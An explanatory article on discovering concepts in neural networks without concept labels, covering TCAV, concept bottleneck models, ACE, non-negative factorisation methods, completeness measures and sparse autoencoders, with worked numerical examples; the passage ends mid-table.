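# Discovering concepts without concept labels, and testing whether they are interpretable and actionable

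## What it means to discover a concept without labels

Concept discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its methods search a trained network, or a body of unlabelled data, for concepts, which are properties that people can recognise across many inputs, such as "striped" in photographs or "legal language" in text. In supervised methods, a person first chooses the concept and marks which examples show it. Discovery methods use no such labels and return a cluster of inputs, or a unit or direction inside the network, and someone then has to work out what, if anything, it stands for. It is only a candidate concept until someone shows that it matches a human concept.

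### Activations, directions and two kinds of label

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers, called the activation, which feeds the next layer. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) write the activation at layer l for an input x as f_l(x), a vector of m numbers, one for each neuron. An activation is therefore a point in m-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector v, usually scaled to length one, and the inner product f_l(x) · v measures how far the activation lies along it. If the activations for photographs of striped things lie far along v and those for photographs of plain things do not, v is a candidate for the concept "striped".

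A single neuron is the simplest direction, since it is one axis of the space. Researchers once hoped to interpret networks one neuron at a time, but many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Most later work therefore looks for directions that combine many neurons.

A class label is the correct answer to the task, such as "zebra" for a photograph of a zebra, while a concept label records whether an example has some property, such as stripes, whatever the task is. An ordinary classifier needs class labels for training. Concept labels are additional annotations, and a single image may need hundreds of them.

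### Two methods that need concept labels

Kim and colleagues devised a widely used method for associating a direction in a network's activation space with a chosen concept. To test whether stripes matter to a zebra classifier, for example, an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to this classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped side.

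The next step, testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures how the output responds when the activation moves in that direction. Let h(a) be the zebra score as a function of the activation a. The directional derivative ∇h(a) · v is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activation moves a little toward "striped". The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which this rate is positive. It ignores the size of the rate, so a score of 0.9 means that a small move toward "striped" raises the zebra score in 90% of the zebra photographs, not that stripes account for 90% of the decision.

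A concept can be defined with few examples. For a test on dumbbells, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more to the network's recognition of dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. But any set of pictures, even a random one, yields a vector. To guard against meaningless vectors, they refit each concept's vector many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and drop the concept unless its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test removed a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras in one layer. They also trained networks on pictures with printed captions of varying reliability, and used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely matched that reliance.

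Concept bottleneck models build concepts into the network from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a model into two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into scores for a fixed list of concepts, and the second part, f, predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the full prediction is f(g(x)). Every training example needs a class label and a full set of concept labels. Developers can train the two parts independently, one after the other, or jointly. In joint training, a weight λ sets how much concept errors count relative to task errors.

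Accuracy need not fall much. The joint model grades arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs. Its root mean square error was 0.418, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model misclassified 19.9%, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. A person can also correct individual concept scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, they can change that score, and the grade changes with it. In a simulation, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the knee error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections help only if the scores match the concepts. When Koh and colleagues set λ so low that the match weakened, inserting the true values made the grades slightly less accurate.

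Concept labels require a lot of annotation. The knee data contain 36,369 observations, with clinical signs assessed by radiologists. The bird data contain 11,788 photographs with 312 yes-or-no attributes each, or about 3.7 million labels. Each label came from one crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and the workers disagreed over such matters as whether a belly was red or rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled as having black wings, all of them received that label. After dropping rare attributes, they kept 112. The vote removed noise, but it also gave every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if the individual photographs differed.

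Even labels on this scale do not guarantee that a score measures the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) traced the learned concepts back to the image and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a later test in which researchers masked the part of the image that showed a concept, and the models still gave values for that concept.

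A good argument for discovering concepts without labels is that people can only label concepts they have already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Nobody listing concepts for fish would include fingers, and a study limited to fins and scales would miss what the models rely on. This is a better argument than the usual one, the cost of labelling, which *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) makes for CAVs and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) repeats for bottlenecks.

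### What "without concept labels" leaves in

The phrase excludes one thing, the marking of individual examples for individual concepts. Human judgement can still enter by other routes.

Methods that discover concepts without concept labels can still depend on other labels, most commonly class labels. For example, if a method looks for concepts in a zebra classifier, training on the label "zebra" has already shaped the activations it analyzes. Sinha and Zhang call this weak supervision and place methods on a spectrum from full annotation to automatic discovery.

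A pretrained vision-language model brings in far more. The standard example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map their inputs into a shared space. Training compares every image in a batch of N with each of the batch's N captions by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched pairs. After training on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet, the model can score how well a new phrase fits a new image. It matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images ResNet-50 was trained on.

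With such a model, anyone can type "striped" and get a concept score for every photograph in a collection. Nobody has labelled the photographs for stripes, but the model learned the word from captions that many people wrote. Researchers never agreed on what to call this. Radford and colleagues list four earlier methods that learned from images paired with text, which their inventors variously described as unsupervised, self-supervised, weakly supervised and supervised.

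The same difficulty arises with language models, which can list concepts for a task or name a candidate that another method has found. Sinha and Zhang count models with machine-annotated concepts as supervised because concept labels still guide the training. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses the established term "label-free" for bottlenecks that don't need hand annotation. Both usages are defensible, so a reader has to check in each case where the concept names came from.

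Some methods start without any words, such as clustering activations or training a sparse autoencoder (a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few learned directions). Yeh and colleagues cite a result that meaningful hidden variables cannot be derived in a completely unsupervised way, so the designer of such a method has to build in assumptions about what a concept looks like. A person or a language model must still name the resulting clusters or directions.

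### Propose, name, test

Sharkey and colleagues contrast two ways to interpret a network. A researcher can start from a human concept and look for the part of the network that corresponds to it, as in TCAV, or start from the network's parts and ask what each is for. They divide the second approach into three steps, which are proposing a candidate (decomposition), naming it (description) and testing the name (validation). If the test fails, the researcher looks for a better name or a better way to divide the network into parts.

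When a language model supplies the concepts, the name comes first, and the method then searches for a matching score. Some methods deliberately stop before naming the concept. Yeh and colleagues describe a tool that displays random directions in activation space and lets a user rotate them until one looks meaningful enough to label. This still takes human time, though much less than annotating a dataset.

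The name given to a component is a hypothesis, however well it fits the examples that suggested it. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have often treated such hypotheses as conclusions. They propose testing whether someone who knows the description can predict how active the component will be on a new input and how removing it will affect what happens downstream.

### Three claims about one camel

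Someone who says that a network "has a camel-hump concept" is making three claims: that the candidate concept is a real regularity that recurs in new data, that "camel hump" is the right name for it, and that the model uses it, so changing it would change the output. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

A discovered direction can reflect a real regularity that the model uses and still be given the wrong name. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a network can do well in training by classing green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. Suppose a discovery method applied to this network returns a direction that tracks sandy ground. A researcher looks at the twenty photographs furthest along it,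 sees a camel in every one and names it "camel hump". The regularity is real, because new desert pictures land at the same end, and the model uses it, because removing it lowers the camel score. More pictures of camels in deserts won't expose the wrong name, since they all contain both hump and sand. A picture of an empty dune or of a camel in snow would, because it contains only one of the two.

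Real classifiers make this kind of mistake. In an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a recognition system found cows in alpine pastures but missed or misdescribed cows on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports the opposite error, in which a network might label a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) provides a benchmark that tests CLIP for this problem. It places 33 classes of object, including the Arabian camel, against the same backgrounds, such as desert, snow, forest and water, to distinguish reliance on the object from reliance on the background.

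Suppose we correct the name to "sandy ground" and the developers retrain the network on camels in zoos, snowfields and car parks. The new network may still have a direction that tracks sand, now correctly named, but the camel score no longer depends on it. A classifier trained to detect sand from the activations would still succeed, because it detects only correlation. Koh and colleagues raise the same concern about their x-ray example, where one may find a combination of neurons that predicts a narrow joint space and still not know whether it affects the grade.

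TCAV goes further because it measures how the output responds, but it can also mislead. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that sorts animals purely by colour, in a dataset where 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. The vectors for "cat" and for colour may then be so close that TCAV links "cat" to the output, even though turning a white cat into a white dog would not change the output.

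A model can also use a direction that has no regularity. Pushing the activation far enough along a random direction will probably change the camel score, because the score depends on the whole activation. But the pictures at the far end of that direction may have nothing in common that a person could recognise, in which case no name for it would be correct. The three claims are therefore not wholly independent, because a name can be correct only if there is a regularity.

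A candidate concept is interpretable when its name lets a person predict when it is active. Suppose a candidate is active for an empty dune but not for a camel in the snow. The name "sandy ground" would let a person predict both cases correctly, whereas "camel hump" would lead them to get both wrong.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) uses "actionable" broadly, for any interpretability work whose insights guide decisions outside the field. By that definition, the discovery about sand is actionable once it prompts a developer to collect photographs of camels in snow. In a narrower sense, a single candidate is actionable when changing it changes the output as its name suggests, without much unrelated damage. The paper includes both the expected change and the limited damage among its criteria, and it separates whether people can understand an explanation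 from whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

The clause about unrelated damage is important in the camel example. Removing the direction from desert photographs lowers the camel score, but we would expect that whether the direction represents the hump or the sand. Suppose the classifier also has a class for the Gila monster, a desert lizard. If the lizard's score falls too, the hump can't explain it, but this is what should happen if the network relies on sand.

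## Finding concepts by grouping or factorising activations

One way to find candidate concepts in an image classifier is to cut photographs into pieces, group the pieces that produce similar activations, and treat each group as a candidate. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduces ACE, an algorithm that uses this method to explain one class at a time. ACE needs only the trained classifier and some photographs of the class.

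### ACE step by step

Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 of the 1,000 classes that Inception-V3, a standard image classifier, can recognise. For the police van class, for example, ACE starts with 50 photographs and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gives 145 segments per photograph and 7,250 for the class. The cuts follow changes in colour, not the outlines of known objects. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, while smaller ones tend to contain parts, such as a wheel, or textures, such as asphalt.

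ACE then resizes each segment to the classifier's input size, runs it through the classifier and records the activation at a late layer. It groups the activations into 25 clusters using k-means, a standard algorithm in which each cluster's centre is the average of its members. ACE keeps only the 40 segments closest to each centre, so at most 1,000 of the 7,250 remain. It also drops small clusters and clusters that come from only a few photographs, because a patch of grass in one photograph provides little information about police vans.

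Finally, ACE treats the segments in each remaining cluster as examples of a concept, computes a concept activation vector from them and ranks the clusters by TCAV score. Analysts therefore don't have to collect example pictures themselves.

Some of the rankings are unsurprising. For police vans, the lettering on the side mattered and the asphalt did not. For basketball, however, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues looked through 50 training photographs of basketball and found jerseys in 48 of them.

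### Testing the clusters

Thirty people took two tests. In the first, they saw six segments and had to pick the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. In the second, they saw four segments from one cluster and four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They then described the set they chose in one word, and on average 56% of them gave the most common word or a synonym.

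The clusters are clearly coherent, although this is partly because ACE discards everything far from a cluster's centre. The evidence that they have a definite meaning is weaker. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". These names give different predictions about whether a photograph of someone's legs belongs in the cluster, and we can't tell from a vote which prediction is right.

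Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance of concepts by adding and removing them in 1,000 new photographs. With only the five highest-ranked concepts visible, the classifier reached about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those five made it misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had got right. But as Yeh and colleagues note in their 2022 review, a photograph with pieces cut out looks unlike anything in the training data. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the cutting itself.

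Another test avoids this problem. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four top concepts at random positions on a blank background. The classifier identified the right class in more than 80% of these collages for 20 classes, and in more than 40% for over half of the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The collages look unnatural, which should make the right answer less likely, so the segments must contain much of the information the classifier uses. For example, the classifier can often recognise a zebra from pieces of its skin, without the animal's shape.

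### What segments and clusters miss

ACE can only find concepts that fit in a patch of pixels, so its candidates can't include properties such as a building being symmetrical or a table having three legs. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that more abstract concepts may be hard to extract this way.

Segmentation can also go wrong with ordinary objects. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, applied a similar method to street scenes and everyday photographs, and found that it could split one bedroom wall or one patterned blanket into several pieces. They compared their clusters with 27 categories that people had marked in the everyday photographs, dividing the area that a cluster and a category share by the area they cover together, then averaging over the categories. Merging the smallest and most irregular pieces with their neighbours did not by itself improve this score, which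 went from 10.1% to 10.0%.

Changing the clustering helped more. K-means works poorly when some clusters are much more spread out than others, as is often the case with concepts. So Huang and colleagues made 200 small clusters and joined neighbouring ones until 27 remained, which raised the overlap to 11.6%. They then trained another network to predict the cluster labels from whole photographs, so that context could correct errors such as a piece of wall mistaken for sky. This raised the overlap to 14.3%.

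That is still a poor match, but not every mismatch is an error. The method found separate clusters for human faces and for skiers. People recognise both concepts, but separating them lowers the score because the dataset's annotators had marked both as "person".

Rare concepts are a more serious problem. Suppose two of the fifty police vans carry a distinctive sticker, and the classifier relies on it whenever it appears. ACE would discard the sticker because it comes from too few photographs, the same rule that removes irrelevant grass. Nothing in the output would show that a concept was missing. Huang and colleagues warn that their method may also fail to recognise under-represented concepts.

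The choice of photographs also affects which concepts look important. Jerseys became a basketball concept because the photographs showed basketball games rather than balls on shelves. ACE identified this concept correctly, but it might have produced a different list for the same classifier if given a different collection of basketball photographs.

The results also depend on which network supplies the activations. When Huang and colleagues replaced their encoder, trained on images without class labels, with one trained to classify ImageNet, the overlap fell from 14.3% to 10.1%. Segments around objects tended to expand into the surroundings. They suggest that training with class labels had led the network to use context. What counts as similar therefore depends on the network, though this is no reason to explain a particular classifier using another network's activations. ACE found three ocean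 clusters, for wavy, calm and shiny water, all with high scores. Ghorbani and colleagues could not say whether the classifier treats these differently or whether they should be a single concept.

Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, search for concepts without segments or clusters. They draw random directions in activation space and keep those that affect a class unusually strongly. Testing 500 directions at the 5% level would produce an average of 25 false positives even if none of the directions mattered, so they use a method from genetics that limits the share of false discoveries. In a simulation with 2,000 points, three classes and 20 hidden units, the selected directions generally matched the boundaries between classes. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, though,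 so a random direction will rarely be close to any particular concept.

### Factorising the activations

K-means puts each segment in one cluster, even if the segment shows both stripes and grass. Matrix factorisation can represent such a segment as a mixture of both. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) replaced ACE's clustering with matrix factorisation in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, and called the resulting method ICE.

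ICE doesn't need segmentation, because the late layers of many image classifiers divide the picture into a grid and compute a separate activation for each position. ICE stacks these activations as the rows of a matrix A, with one column per channel. It then uses non-negative matrix factorisation to find two smaller matrices, U and W, that have no negative entries and satisfy A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept at one position. The user chooses the number of concepts.

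Here is an example with three positions, three channels and two concepts. The first position shows stripes, the second shows grass and the third shows both.

```
     A             U           W

  2  1  0        1  0       2  1  0
  0  1  2   =    0  1   ×   0  1  2
  2  2  2        1  1
```

The third row of U gives the third position one unit of each concept, which matches its activations: (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 2) = (2, 2, 2). Apart from rescaling or swapping the concepts, no other pair of non-negative directions fits exactly. Any other direction would have to be a mixture of these two rows. A mixture with a negative amount of stripes has a negative first channel, one with a negative amount of grass has a negative third channel, and two directions strictly between the rows could not reproduce both rows. The directions are seldom so clearly determined for larger matrices.

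Clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, can be written the same way. All three methods choose U and W to minimise the sum of squared differences between A and UW, but under different constraints.

| Method | Constraint | Directions found in the example | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of U has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | (2, 1, 0) and (1, 1.5, 2) | Second cluster only |
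| PCA | Rows of W are at right angles; negative numbers allowed | (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) | 2 and 0 |
| Non-negative factorisation | No negative numbers in U or W | (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | 1 and 1 |

K-means has to put the third position with either the stripes or the grass, and the two choices fit equally well. PCA fits all three positions exactly, but describes the grass as one unit of (1, 1, 1) minus one unit of (1, 0, −1). Neither direction has an obvious name. Non-negative factorisation only adds components together, which is closer to how we describe the contents of a picture.

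This general approach is called dictionary learning, because W acts as a dictionary of directions used to rebuild each activation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) credits *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) with bringing the three methods and sparse autoencoders together in this way.

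ICE also shows how much each concept contributes to a class score. Suppose the three positions make up a whole picture and the zebra score is the average activation multiplied by the weights (4, 1, 1). The stripes direction has a weight of 2×4 + 1×1 = 9 and the grass direction 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. On average, the picture contains 2/3 of a unit of each, so stripes contribute 9 × 2/3 = 6 and grass contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2, for a zebra score of 8. When the factorisation is only approximate, the contributions add up to the score computed from UW, which may differ from the classifier's real score.

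Zhang and colleagues compared several factorisation methods using computed measures and experiments with people. Non-negative factorisation did best at reproducing the classifier's predictions and producing concepts that made sense to people. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) describes the same experiments as showing that ICE is more interpretable and faithful than ACE.

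*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) extends the method. It can break a concept into sub-concepts, which helps when one direction covers several things, and it estimates each concept's importance differently. It also traces a concept back to the pixels responsible, which takes some extra mathematics because the amounts in U come from an optimisation and not from a simple formula. CRAFT assumes that activations are never negative. As *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out, this holds for any network whose layer ends in ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, but not for every network.

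In one example, a classifier labelled the famous photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". Using CRAFT, Fel and colleagues traced the error to two concepts, which they call "dirt" and "ski pants". Their explanation is that photographs of shovels often show dirt, or people in ski pants clearing snow. This is plausible, and they could not have found it from a heat map of important pixels. But the label "ski pants" is only a hypothesis, and the concept might be "thick pale fabric".

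### Completeness

A list of important concepts may still leave out most of what the classifier uses. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) proposed measuring how complete a set of concepts is by replacing the activation with the concept scores alone and checking how much of the classifier's accuracy can be recovered.

Let φ(x) be the activation for input x and h the rest of the network, so that the full model is f(x) = h(φ(x)). Let v(x) be the list of concept scores, found by taking the inner product of the activation with each concept direction and setting low values to zero. A small network g tries to turn the scores back into an activation, which h then classifies. The completeness of the concepts c₁, …, cₘ is

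η(c₁, …, cₘ) = (sup_g P[y = argmax h(g(v(x)))] − a_r) / (P[y = argmax f(x)] − a_r),

where y is the true class, a_r is the accuracy of random guessing and sup_g means that we use the best g available. Suppose a classifier of 50 animals is right 90% of the time. Guessing would give 2%. If the concept scores alone give 68%, completeness is (68 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 0.75.

Completeness belongs to the whole set. Imagine a model whose inputs are coin flips and whose output says whether the number of heads is odd. If every flip is a concept, the set has a completeness of 1. Leave out a single flip and completeness drops to 0, because the others do no better than guessing. To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues use ConceptSHAP, which applies a formula from game theory:

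sᵢ = Σ_S [(m − |S| − 1)! |S|! / m!] × [η(S ∪ {cᵢ}) − η(S)],

where S runs over all sets of the other concepts. In words, we add the concepts one at a time in every possible order and average how much completeness rises when cᵢ arrives. With two coin flips, each gets 1/2. The scores always add up to the completeness of the full set.

Yeh and colleagues also search for complete sets directly. Their method adjusts the concept directions and g together to predict the class, while favouring directions that lie close to their nearest image patches and differ from one another. They tested it on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, only five of which affected the labels. Twenty graduate students took part, with eight testing each method. They looked at the ten nearest patches for each discovered concept and named the shape the patches had in common.

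| Method | Relevant shapes found (of 5) | Answers matching the most common one (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| ACE, with segments | 2.8 | 4.8 |

The students agreed almost perfectly about ACE's concepts, even though ACE had found only about three of the five shapes that mattered and had found some shapes twice. So people can agree on what a cluster shows even when the clusters together describe the model poorly. However, the test favours the new method, because several of the labels depended on combinations of shapes that a TCAV score can miss.

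A complete set of concepts can also mean nothing to people. In the stripes and grass example, PCA's directions and the non-negative ones carry exactly the same information, because we can calculate either pair of scores from the other. Without the step that sets low scores to zero, the two pairs would be equally complete, yet only one pair matches anything we would recognise in the picture. Even a random direction carries some information about the class, as Yeh and colleagues observe in their 2022 review, so a large enough set of random directions could score well on completeness.

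In a classifier of film reviews, for example, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97. Two consist mostly of negative phrases and one of praise such as "excellent" and "perfectly". The fourth includes fragments like "remember awaiting return of the jedi with almost", and they say only that it seems to discuss the plot. Adding such fragments to reviews raised the average score from 0.516 to 0.594, so the classifier responds to them, but this doesn't explain what they have in common. Yeh and colleagues suggest that high completeness with incoherent concepts may mean that a network relies on things that are hard to explain to people.

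Concepts can also score high on completeness without reproducing the model's behaviour, because the formula compares predictions with the true classes, and two classifiers can both be right 90% of the time but make different mistakes. Kůr and colleagues instead measure the error in recovering the model's own outputs from the concepts. They prove that this output error is at most the reconstruction error (the gap between A and UW) multiplied by the most that the rest of the network can magnify a change. When they tested five methods on ResNet-50 activations just before the final layer, the output error was only about a quarter of this limit. Most of the reconstruction error fell in directions that hardly affected the output. These guarantees apply to PCA as well as to non-negative factorisation, and Kůr and colleagues say that what the concepts mean must be evaluated separately.

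### Classifiers that learn their own concepts

The methods so far explain an existing classifier. Another option is to train a classifier that must predict through a small set of concepts, which it learns using class labels but no concept labels. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) compared several such models in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*.

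A self-explaining neural network (SENN) compresses each image into a few concept scores that a decoder uses to rebuild the image, and it also computes how relevant each concept is to each class. BotCL adds an attention mechanism to score the concepts. One version of BotCL learns by rebuilding the image, and a contrastive version learns to give different classes different concept scores.

De Santis and colleagues' Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM) treats each concept as either on or off. It also gives each concept an embedding, a list of 128 numbers that records details such as the colour or size of a vehicle. The model learns to classify each image and to rebuild it, and training keeps each concept active on a set share of the images, such as a fifth. To predict a class, the model adds up the weights of the active concepts. It computes those weights from the embeddings, so they can change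 from one image to the next.

The table shows the results for models built on ResNet-18, a small standard network. The models had 20 concepts for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, 30 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet and 112 for 200 bird species. To calculate F1, De Santis and colleagues matched the learned concepts to ones that people had labelled. F1 is 1 if a learned concept is active on exactly the images labelled with the matching concept, and both false alarms and misses lower it.

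| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Tiny ImageNet accuracy | Bird accuracy | CIFAR-100 concept F1 | Bird concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 59.5% | 57.6% | 68.0% | – | – |
| LCBM | 57.9% | 57.8% | 60.5% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| SENN | 43.5% | 38.2% | 44.8% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| BotCL, contrastive | 33.7% | 33.6% | 51.1% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| BotCL, rebuilding | 7.5% | 6.6% | 20.1% | 0.38 | 0.34 |

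LCBM is clearly the most accurate of the concept models here. De Santis and colleagues say it never loses more than 1–2% accuracy compared with the ordinary network, but for birds it lost 7.4 points. With a larger starting network, that gap shrank to 0.6 points.

The comparison isn't quite even, because SENN and BotCL pass on a single number for each concept, while LCBM passes on up to 128. Some of LCBM's accuracy may therefore come from details in the embeddings unrelated to the concept's apparent meaning. If "wings" is on for two birds and the model gives it a different weight for each, a person who knows only that both have wings can't predict the result.

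The F1 scores are encouraging, but they depend on what counts as a concept. For CIFAR-100, the labelled concepts are groups of classes, such as large carnivores, so a good match shows that the model has grouped similar classes, not that it has found a property like stripes. The bird attributes are a better test, and the F1 of 0.55 there means that many of the learned concepts matched only loosely.

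De Santis and colleagues also asked 72 people to find the odd image out, to pick another image of the same concept and to name concepts. LCBM beat BotCL by up to 25% on the first task and up to 64% on the second, and participants named its concepts more consistently. The study drew its images from those that activated each concept most strongly, so it shows that the clearest examples make sense but gives less evidence about the rest. One concept whose top images show trucks was also active for a photograph of a turtle. The concept counted against "turtle" and the model still classified the photograph correctly, but anyone who trusted the concept's name would have expected a truck.

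## Sparse autoencoders, and whether they find a unique set of concepts

The methods described so far usually look for a few dozen concepts at a time. But a language model deals with thousands of subjects, and its activation for a single word may reflect many of them. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for thousands of candidate concepts at once. Many researchers hoped to use them to list every concept in a model, and perhaps even to check that the model would never lie. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) points out that this hope assumes a single correct list exists.

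### Superposition

An activation of m numbers has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A model could represent more than m concepts if their directions overlapped, which is called superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the hope that only a few concepts are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word), so that a sparse code can still represent the activation.

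For example, two numbers could represent four concepts. Let (1, 0) stand for legal language, (−1, 0) for recipes, (0, 1) for French and (0, −1) for Spanish. A contract in French then has the activation (1, 1). To read it, we take the inner product with each direction and set negative results to 0, which gives 1 for legal language, 1 for French and 0 for the other two. The scheme fails when concepts with opposite directions appear together. A lawsuit over a recipe would have the activation (1, 0) + (−1, 0) = (0, 0), which loses both concepts, but this matters little if such texts are rare.

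Superposition would explain why so many individual neurons respond to unrelated kinds of input. In this example, the first neuron depends on both legal language and recipes, so no single name fits it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE learns its dictionary of directions by encoding each activation and then decoding it. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the two steps as

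z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation h into a list z of strengths, one per feature. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by its strength and adds up the results to get ĥ, the reconstruction of h. The vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned constants.

In the basic version, σ is ReLU, and training minimises

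‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F),

where F is the number of features. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total strength of the features, and α controls how much it counts. Without the penalty, a dictionary with two features per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative values, could reproduce every activation perfectly, and we would learn nothing from it.

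Suppose the activation is h = (3, 4.5) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, with constants of −5, −5 and 0, and the decoder's constant is zero.

```
Feature 1:  3 − 5                  = −2     →  0
Feature 2:  4.5 − 5                = −0.5   →  0
Feature 3:  0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5    =  5.4   →  5.4

Reconstruction:  5.4 × (0.6, 0.8)  =  (3.24, 4.32)
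Squared error:   0.24² + 0.18²     =  0.09
```

With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 0.63. Another encoder could give strengths of 3, 4.5 and 0, which reconstruct the activation exactly. Its loss would be higher, at 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75, so training would favour the single feature. With α = 0.01, training would favour the exact reconstruction, which has a loss of 0.075, compared with 0.144 for the single feature. The concepts an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of α.

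The penalty also makes strengths too small. In the example, lowering the strength from 5.4 to 5.35 makes the reconstruction slightly worse but reduces the total loss. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. They keep the k highest encoder scores for each activation and set the rest to zero. With k = 1 and no constants, the scores in the example are 3, 4.5 and 5.4, and TopK keeps only 5.4. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any score below it to zero.

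Researchers first used SAEs on small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, in 2023. By 2024 they had trained SAEs on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2026 SAEs remain a common research tool for both language and vision models. For instance, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on two large models that turn texts into vectors. But researchers still disagree about whether the features are a model's own concepts or only one convenient way of dividing up its activations.

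### Several dictionaries for the same data

Reconstructing the data well isn't enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has found a unique set of concepts. Without further assumptions, unsupervised learning has infinitely many equally correct solutions, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, by Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, cites 2019 work by Locatello and others for this point.

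Suppose a model represents "food" as (1, 0) and "potatoes" as (0, 1). A text about bread has the activation (3, 0), and a text about chips, which are both food and potatoes, has (3, 3). The table gives three dictionaries that reconstruct both activations exactly. Their directions are not scaled to length one, as is usual, but scaling would change only the strengths and not the reconstructions.

| Dictionary | Directions | Strengths for bread | Strengths for chips |
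|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 3 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| B | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 3 and 0 | 0 and 3 |
| C | (1, 0) and (−1, 1) | 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 |

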